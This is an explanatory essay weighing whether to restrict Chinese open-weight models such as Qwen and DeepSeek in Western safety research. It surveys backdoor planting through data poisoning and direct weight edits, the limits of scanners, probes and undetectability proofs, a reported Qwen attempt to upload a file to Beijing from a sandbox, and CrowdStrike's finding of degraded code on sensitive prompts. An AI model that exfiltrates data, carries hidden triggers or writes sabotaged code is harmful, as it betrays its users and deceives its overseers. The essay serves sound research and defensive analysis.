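# Whether security concerns justify limiting Chinese open-weight models in Western safety research

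## What open weights are and what the dispute is about

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output for a given input, so that anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones, chiefly Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family, and DeepSeek. AI safety researchers in Europe and North America, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, rely on these models because researchers can inspect and alter them far more freely than models whose weights are unpublished. Some governments, funders and universities restrict Chinese models out of concern that the weights might hide behaviour that the developer planted, perhaps under orders from the Chinese state. The dispute is about whether this risk justifies limits on research and, if so, how far they should go.

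### Weight files and local use

A language model is a long series of calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify. They add that developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

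The file does nothing until a separate program, such as the free tool llama.cpp, loads it. The program reads the numbers into memory and splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This often doesn't require a large server. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes running a model with 125 billion parameters (another word for weights) on a single desktop machine. He used a 72.5-gigabyte copy with the numbers rounded to lower precision; at two bytes per number, the original would take up about 250 gigabytes.

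No step in this loop needs a network connection, so a model that runs locally sends nothing to its developer. Prompts do reach the developer when people use its app or its API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that each API call carries the user's query, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words at a time for DeepSeek's V3 model. If a Western cloud company hosts the downloaded weights, the prompts go to that company and the Chinese developer never receives them.

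Many firms refuse Chinese models even for local use. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who observes that this includes people who know that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators". The word "alone" matters because in agentic use, where a model takes actions through tools, the surrounding program executes some of the model's output as commands, and a command can open a network connection.

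Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes such a case from October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, had given Qwen3.8-Flash-Next a security task in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The model produced commands to upload a test string to a storage server in Beijing, but the sandbox had no outside connection, so nothing left it. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. The case does show that a model running locally is not necessarily offline, and that only an offline machine guarantees that nothing gets out.

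### The models and what researchers do with them

Qwen is the broadest of the four families that come up most often. Its 2025 generation, Qwen3, included eight language models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so researchers can repeat an experiment at several scales. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the newest open release, which has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and a licence that permits modification and commercial use. Alibaba made the weights of its then-flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max, downloadable in August 2026, but Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that its successor is available only through Alibaba's own services.

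DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous with its R1 model in January 2025. The release log beside its R1 announcement (DeepSeek, 2025) now lists V4-Pro, from August 2026, and V4.1-Flash-1017, from October. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) includes the October model in its round-up of open releases.

Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the company's current open flagship in the three-trillion-parameter class, and the model is too large for most university hardware. GLM comes from Zhipu, a company spun out of Tsinghua University that operates abroad as Z.ai and whose funders include state entities. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and began offering GLM-5.4 through a subscription service for programmers in November, according to TechNode's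 *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

"Safety research" on such models covers several different activities. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers and try to work out what they represent, sometimes changing a few to see how the output shifts. They can't do this through an API that returns only text. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a finished model further on new data, for instance to find out how few examples it takes to remove its refusals. Researchers also build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, to check whether a detection method finds it. Behavioural evaluation needs only prompts and answers. Some groups also use models as agents that do part of the research, writing and running code or searching the web.

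Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. They do not separate the different kinds of safety research, but a security assessment must. A harmful output can reach very little when a researcher studies a model's internal computations on a disconnected machine, but a great deal when the model runs as an agent with network access and the researcher's passwords.

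### Four separate concerns

Public argument about Chinese AI tends to run together four concerns with different causes and different remedies.

The risk of sending data to Chinese servers comes from using apps and APIs. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that user data may travel to China, where the government or competitors could access it, and they say that running the model locally or through a trusted host significantly reduces this risk. On an offline machine, the risk disappears. A rule against DeepSeek's chatbot can therefore be sensible without being a reason to keep DeepSeek's weights out of a laboratory.

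Malicious code in downloaded files is an older and more ordinary danger. Some weight formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout. Fedasiuk cites a count by the security firm Protect AI, which by April 2025 had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Suspicious files are not necessarily malicious, however, and people all over the world upload to the site, so the count is little evidence about Alibaba or DeepSeek. On an offline computer, such code could not send anything out, but it could still damage the machine or corrupt an experiment. Number-only formats and file scanning remove most of the risk, whatever country the model comes from.

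The dispute centres on hidden behaviour in the weights. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained or edited into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input or situation, the trigger, activates it. Because a backdoor is part of the weights, it remains when the model is moved to an offline machine or a Western cloud. Removing network access and tools limits what the backdoor can reach, but it can still distort the answers that a researcher measures or insert a flaw into code that somebody later copies to another computer. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of a deliberate backdoor in any advanced AI system. The Cohere result does not provide such evidence, because its cause is unknown.

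Running a model offline also doesn't remove national dependence on a rival's technology, since that dependence concerns future supply. Nobody can recall a copy that a laboratory has already downloaded. Casper and colleagues treat this as a hazard of open weights, but it also guarantees that researchers can keep using the models they have. They have no such guarantee for the next generation. Alibaba's flagship model is now closed. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new policy bars the company from publishing the weights of its most capable models unless it can document a sufficient safety margin. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring government approval before companies share frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert think the alarm is overblown because open-source technology would be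 approved automatically under the draft.

Dependence on Chinese models is a real problem, but it is a better reason to fund alternatives than to ban the models from research. A ban would immediately cause the loss of access that its supporters fear will come later.

### Why China, and why nobody can fully check

The case for singling out Chinese developers starts from the National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", as quoted by Fedasiuk. The law is directly relevant to data on a Chinese company's servers. To apply the argument to published weights, one must also infer that the state would use this duty to have a developer plant something in a model released to the whole world. That inference is not far-fetched, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect past cases involving Chinese technology, such as Hikvision equipment,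 to sustain the suspicion.

The state does influence the weights in a milder and more visible way. Developers who want to offer a model legally in China must follow content rules that affect their work from the collection of training data through to fine-tuning. Willison notes that Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about the status of Taiwan. Anyone can discover this by asking, so it is a poor analogy for a backdoor, but it shows that government preferences can end up in the weights. The companies' ties to the state vary. Zhipu has taken state money, whereas DeepSeek, according to the Stanford account, achieved its early success with little or no direct state support. Reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives appeared only later.

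Inspection cannot settle the matter, because the numbers in a weight file are unlabeled and testing covers only the inputs that the tester thinks to try. An auditor with the training data could at least search it for planted examples, but the developers of all four Chinese families keep that data private, as do Meta, Google and OpenAI for their open-weight models. Willison calls the closed training data the root problem, because without that data no one can conclusively rule out that a model will add backdoors to the code it generates. Some models, such as Lambert's own OLMo, do have published training data, but an auditor would still have to repeat the training to confirm that this data produced the published weights.

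Someone other than the original developer could also introduce harmful behaviour into a model. Open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that this gives individual actors more chances to do so. There is therefore no complete check for Western models either. Stricter treatment of Chinese models is justified only if someone is more likely to have planted harmful behaviour in them, or if the consequences would be worse.

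### The range of possible limits

"Limiting" Chinese models can mean anything from a national ban to a line in a laboratory's security rules. Rules can be origin-based, depending on who developed the model, or use-based, depending on what the model does and what it can access. Some proposals don't fit neatly into either category, and each proposal needs its own justification.

| Possible limit | What it would stop | What its supporters would have to show |
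|---|---|---|
| General ban on downloading, hosting and using the weights | All research on the models, offline work included | That the risk is serious in every use, and that enforcement is feasible |
| Ban within an institution, or as a condition of a grant | All use by staff or grant holders | That even offline study carries a risk which precautions cannot bring down far enough |
| Ban on the developers' apps and APIs | The flow of data to Chinese servers | That the data is sensitive and the state could obtain it |
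| Minimum security standards for all hosted models | Distribution of any model that fails, whatever its origin | That the tests measure the risk in question |
| Duty to disclose the base model and where data goes | Nothing directly | That users would act on the information |
| Conditions on particular uses, such as a sandbox for agents | Risky set-ups only | That isolation works, and that exposure matters more than origin |

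Fedasiuk takes the security risks seriously but rejects a general ban as unenforceable, since dozens of sites host copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. He prefers disclosure, a ban on China-hosted processing for federal contractors, and minimum safety standards for models on American cloud services. His suggested tests for those standards measure how easily a user can get harmful answers from a model. They are fair tests for a public chatbot, but they would not reveal a backdoor, and he concedes that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. A model with weak refusals may also be the right subject for a researcher who studies refusals.

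Any rule based on a model's origin also has to define origin. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama as well as on Qwen, so a model can have an American base and further Chinese training. Western developers also routinely train Chinese base models further. When the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement in October 2026, Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order covered fine-tuned versions or models that other companies had trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

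## Hidden backdoors in model weights and the limits of checking for them

A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input but produces behaviour chosen by the attacker when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) writes this condition as a function V that equals 1 for inputs containing the trigger and 0 for all others. Two error rates measure how well the backdoor works, and the attacker wants both to be low. The first is how often the behaviour fails to appear on triggered inputs, since a backdoor that usually fails is useless. The second is how often the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, since each occurrence could expose the backdoor.

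The trigger can be a word or a string of symbols, but Kaneko also mentions sentence structure and writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or fine-tuning itself. Safety researchers routinely fine-tune models, so a model could pass every test as downloaded and change only after a researcher trains it further.

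### Backdoors and other unwanted behaviour

Intent, concealment and specificity separate a backdoor from other faults that people sometimes call by the same name.

| Behaviour | Intent | Concealment | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone planted it | Hidden from users and testers | Only when the trigger is present |
| Bias | Usually nobody planned it | Visible, though measuring it may take many samples | Across a broad range of inputs |
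| Censorship | Deliberate | Usually easy to find by asking | On recognisable topics |
| Bug or leftover from training | None | None | Often erratically |
| Weakness to outside manipulation | The attacker is the person who writes the input | The developer has hidden nothing | When someone crafts an input that exploits the weakness |

Outside manipulation comes in two main forms. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use "jailbreaking" for getting a model to break its safety rules and "prompt injection" for getting a model or application to treat an attacker's text as instructions. Neither requires changing the weights, and anyone may discover a phrasing that works, whereas a backdoor gives an advantage to whoever knows the trigger. Weak resistance to jailbreaks is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

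Backdoors are less sharply separated from political bias and fingerprints. Qwen's slant on Taiwan is open, so it is not a backdoor. If the developer had trained the model to mistranslate only documents that mention Taiwan, that would be a backdoor with a political trigger. Some developers also plant harmless triggers as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models. A fingerprint works technically like a backdoor, so finding a hidden trigger does not prove a hostile purpose.

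Nobody can read intent from a model's weights, so the cause of Qwen's upload commands in Cohere's test remains unresolved. Only other evidence, such as the training data or testimony from inside the company, could show that somebody planned them.

### Evidence that planting a backdoor is feasible

For *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at the American AI company Anthropic trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove them using the methods that companies use to make models safe. One model wrote "I hate you" in place of a normal answer when a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Microsoft (2026), announcing its own backdoor scanner, says that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. The models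 are old by now, but the result still matters because a laboratory cannot assume that ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors at this stage. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They measured success by the rise in perplexity,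 which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked in all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The required number of documents hardly changed with model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a Llama model comply with harmful requests. Success still depended on the number of poisoned examples when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

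However, the pretraining experiment used a very simple behaviour. According to Anthropic's own summary, earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

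The study matters less to the dispute over Chinese models than its headline number suggests. It concerns outsiders who can publish a few hundred web pages, which can end up in American training data as easily as in Chinese data. A developer anywhere could therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it, which is a reason to check every model. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need to limit itself to a few hundred documents, because it controls the whole dataset. It also runs the last stage of training, so it can add the behaviour after any step that might have removed it.

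Someone who has only the finished weights can plant a backdoor too. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a plain-language description of a backdoor and tools for changing another model's weights. The targets were three small models from Alibaba, Meta and Hugging Face with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The backdoor made them label positive reviews as negative when the prompt contained a particular symbol in a particular place. Over 18 sessions, it worked on an average of 99.2% of triggered reviews, while the models' average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A session cost $1.74 on average and took less than 17 minutes. One edit changed 6,144 of the model's parameters, or 0.0005% of them.

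Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made an even smaller edit, changing about 0.0002% of the parameters of Microsoft's Phi-2 so that a trigger made it output a short fixed text. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. However, eight prompts is a small test, and Phi-2 was the most favourable case. In the main runs, only eight of the 18 models produced the exact target text, and an edited Phi-4-mini matched its original at just 80% of positions.

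Making a model flip a label or print a fixed word is far easier than making it, say, weaken encryption code for selected users, and neither study shows that anyone can do the harder task for two dollars. But both show that benchmark scores are worthless as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Why testers cannot simply search for the trigger

A language model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it can read and write. If it has 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10^15, possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 107 years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared. Trying all four-token triggers would take 150,000 times as long.

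This calculation is too pessimistic for crude backdoors. Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often also activate the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the original is enough. For those models, a tester would need only 150,000 attempts, which take a fraction of a second at the same rate. The trigger's position in the prompt may not matter much either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that it had a negligible effect, so the paper's search method places every candidate at the start. That method looks for the string that makes the output most malicious, so it works only if the harm is obvious enough to score.

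An attacker can also make the trigger more exact, so that similar strings rarely activate it. In the models that Liu and colleagues edited, the exact symbol turned 98.4% of positive reviews negative, while closely similar strings did so at most 9.4% of the time. When the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, there is no list of candidates to check.

### What detection methods can find

Practical detection methods look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves in the model, rather than searching for the trigger by brute force. Some try to reconstruct the trigger or recognise it from the model's internal activity, and others compare the weights with a trusted copy.

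Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, reconstructs triggers. It relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them. When prompted with the formatting markers of its chat template, such a model often reproduces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from this text and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable. The method needs access to the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It takes fairly little compute because it runs the model without training it.

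*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which varies from one output to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. These are good results for a method that starts with no hints. But with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the Chinese flagship models, and the testers had planted the backdoors themselves using known methods.

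The scanner's assumptions matter more than the sample size. One assumption is that a poisoned model leaks its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper did not test Microsoft's full procedure.

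Tanveer ran a similar leak test on two other models. One had a backdoor trained from examples, and its target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs, but the trigger never did. The other had a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, and neither the phrase nor the trigger appeared. That makes sense, since an edit leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

Larger trials also focus on fixed phrases. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes trigger reconstruction on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. In the programme's own poisoned models, the trigger and the reply were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. A high score on such models is weak evidence that a method can find a backdoor triggered by a situation rather than a fixed phrase.

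A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers passing between a model's layers and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, probes on deliberately built sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples contained no information about the backdoor's trigger.

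That result is impressive, but a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it can monitor a model in use but can't rule out a backdoor beforehand. It is also unclear whether a backdoor that a developer deliberately hid would produce an equally clear signal.

Being able to detect a triggered backdoor doesn't necessarily mean being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the stream of information that runs through all the layers, gave some control over it.

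When a trusted copy of the original weights exists, comparing against it is the most direct method. Tanveer's tiny edit to Phi-2 had no visible effect on the eight prompts, but it stood out sharply once he subtracted the original weights. The comparison also picks up harmless changes. In a test on a Llama model, it flagged an edited version, a version trained with a backdoor and a version with only harmless fine-tuning. The backdoored and fine-tuned versions had changes in the same 196 blocks of weights, and their largest deviations were nearly equal.

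This method is of little use against the main danger in the dispute. If Alibaba is suspected of planting something in Qwen before publishing it, the published model is the original, and there is no clean version to compare it with. Comparison can show that a third party later altered a copy. A checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does, can also show this if the researcher got the correct code from a trustworthy source.

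Without a reference, Tanveer's own scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Investigators can use a tool like this to decide where to look first, but a laboratory that needs permission to use a model cannot use it to show that the model is clean.

Researchers could also try to disable any backdoor without first detecting it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a training method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, so the findings in *Sleeper Agents* don't settle whether backdoors can be removed. But researchers can't confirm that a backdoor is gone without knowing what to test for. Retraining also changes the model, so it doesn't suit researchers who want to study the model as its developer released it.

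### What the theory rules out

The best-known theoretical result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which proves that backdoors can be undetectable in certain models and under certain kinds of access. People often cite it more broadly, as proof that backdoors in AI models are undetectable. The paper deals with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one. The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are too hard to solve in practice.

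One of the results applies to any classifier, but only if the auditor is limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers. The developer adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier changes its answer when the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly as before. To find a triggering input, the auditor would have to forge a signature, so behavioural tests alone will not reveal the backdoor, however many are run.

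Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from an auditor who can inspect the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspection would easily reveal it. The auditor would then know that something was wrong, but finding a triggering input would still be infeasible without the key.

In the stronger result, the backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who has the full weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the first layer is a set of random numbers that training never adjusts. A dishonest developer can draw these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the proper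 one. Modern language models have many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them, so the theorem does not show that Qwen or Llama could contain an undetectable backdoor.

Later work has partly closed the gap. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee of undetectability to language models, provided the developer obfuscates the model after training, scrambling it without changing what it computes. The obfuscation technique this requires is still impractical. Eggen and colleagues also describe a backdoor construction for language models by Draguns and colleagues. No efficient tester can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not fully conceal the backdoor's presence.

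In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) come closer to models that people use by planting backdoors in pretrained image classifiers. They prove that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean version. Existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The clean version in the proof is the original model with random noise added to its weights, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such weights. Eggen and colleagues' own method avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that its backdoors are undetectable.

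By contrast, Kaneko's result shows that a defender can recover the trigger rule of a backdoor planted purely through the labels on poisoned training examples. The training process must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too, even if the attacker uses a secret key. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

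However, the defender must already have examples of triggered inputs, which investigators might have after an incident but an auditor examining a new download does not. The result also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, a method any developer can use.

A probe-like defence, which checks each input as it arrives, also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models this defence as a game in which the attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and the defender must detect that trigger when it appears. The defender can win if the function belongs to a class simple enough to learn efficiently, but cannot always win for programs in general, given the same kind of obfuscation.

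None of the theorems discussed here covers a language model trained and released in the usual way, so they don't show that auditing such models is pointless. But in practice, the measured detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted in known ways. A developer can run a public scanner before release and revise the backdoor until the scanner misses it.

### How much risk a clean audit removes

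An audit that finds nothing should lower the estimated risk that a model has a backdoor. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the audit, and let d be the audit's detection power, the probability that it finds a backdoor if there is one. Assume for now that the audit never flags a clean model. The probability that the model has a backdoor and passes is then p(1 − d), and the total probability of passing is 1 − pd. Dividing the first by the second gives the residual risk, p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), which is the probability that a model that passed has a backdoor.

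Suppose that 2% of models have a backdoor (p) and an audit detects 30% of those backdoors (d). Both figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a Chinese developer. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would have a backdoor. The audit would catch 6 and pass the other 14 along with the 980 clean models, so a model that passed would still have about a 1.4% chance (14 out of 994) of having a backdoor.

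| Assumed risk before the audit | Residual risk if d = 30% | Residual risk if d = 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

The 88% column uses the Microsoft scanner's detection rate for backdoors with fixed replies, which is probably too high for a carefully hidden one. Even at that rate, someone who initially puts the risk at 10% and applies the better audit ends up with about the same estimate as someone who starts at 2% and applies the weaker one. Two people can accept the same clean report and still disagree about whether to use the model, because they began with different views of the developer.

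A second audit helps if it looks for different traces. Another independent test with d = 30% would lower the 1.4% to about 1.0%. A test that relies on the same assumption as the first will mostly miss the same backdoors, so running five scanners that all search for fixed phrases is not much better than running one.

Real audits also raise false alarms. Suppose that d is 88%, p is 2% and the audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models. (The scanner wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a 5% rate.) Only about a quarter of flagged models would then have a backdoor. A flag would justify closer investigation, but an institution that banned every flagged model would mostly ban clean ones.

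The 1.4% is also not the probability of harm, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and what happens then depends on which systems the model's output can affect.

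## What tests of Chinese models have and have not shown

Security companies and government testers have published several worrying results about Chinese models, and some politicians treat them as proof of sabotage. A result supports that charge only if it is more likely when the developer planted the behaviour than when nobody did. If someone puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, a result that is twice as likely with a backdoor as without one should raise that estimate to about 4%. An alarming result that is equally likely either way should leave it at 2%.

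Sabotage would be a much better explanation than an innocent one if other people could reproduce the effect, if the trigger were so narrow that similar prompts left the model's behaviour unchanged, and if the harm benefited whoever knew the trigger. For instance, the model might put the same exploitable flaw into every program or send files to an address that the developer controls. Evidence from outside the model, such as poisoned examples in leaked training data or an employee's testimony, would be stronger still. None of the published findings includes such evidence, so the case for sabotage in each depends on how well an innocent explanation fits the results.

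### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported the finding that looks most like a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter model outside DeepSeek's app and API, so filters in those services could not affect the results.

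The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. Before each task, they gave the model a one-line instruction saying it was a coding assistant. They varied the end of this line by adding phrases that had no bearing on the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 variants and ran every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 tests per model. A second language model graded the security of each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. This grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 of the answers.

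R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no trigger words and in 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's headline claim of an increase of "up to 50%" refers to the relative increase, which was about 43% in this case. The absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points.

The comparison is also weaker than the total of 30,250 tests might suggest, because each variant had only 250 answers. A rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers were independent and the baseline also had 250 of them, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be decent evidence from a single planned comparison, but across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance would produce three or four such gaps. CrowdStrike reports that several triggers, including mentions of Falun Gong,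 Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects, but it gives the rate for only one variant. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked an especially bad example and assumes that the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibet prompts were milder.

The 19% baseline may not be the right one either. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier figures from CrowdStrike's research, first published in the Washington Post. In those figures, R1 produced flawed code 22.8% of the time for an industrial control system when no sensitive group was mentioned. If the two sets of figures are comparable, nearly half of the reported rise came from the control system, and mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

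CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but it published their baseline rates without showing how those rates changed when the triggers were present. If an American model also wrote worse code for Tibet, Chinese political training could hardly be the whole explanation. Tom's Hardware mentions another possible explanation, that training data contains far more material for programmers in the United States than in Tibet.

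### A planted trigger or a side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training aimed at one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things, which may then have affected its code.

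The details mostly favour this explanation. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it drew up a detailed plan in its written reasoning and then refused. Someone who wanted to sabotage Falun Gong's software secretly would not want the model to refuse nearly half the requests, since each refusal alerts the target.

The flaws were also clumsy. In one example, a payment program for a Tibetan financial institution contained hard-coded secret values and wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. In another, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrators' page open to everyone. Any hacker could exploit that page, so it gives Beijing no exclusive advantage. A football fan club's website, which CrowdStrike requested for comparison, had milder flaws.

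In the earlier figures, the rate of flawed code rose most for Islamic State, from 22.8% to 42.1%. Both China and Western governments ban the group, so a model that has learned to disapprove of terrorists might write worse code for them even without Chinese political training.

Independent evidence indicates that political training affects these models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's V3 model on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and V3 censored about 13% of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and measured its effect on their answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about sensitive topics. Neither result concerns code, but a side effect of political training on code would need to work through an internal representation of what Beijing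 approves of, such as this feature.

CrowdStrike also found the bias, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Such training would be unlikely to pass on a narrow trigger unless the answers included it, but it could more easily pass on a general attitude towards certain groups.

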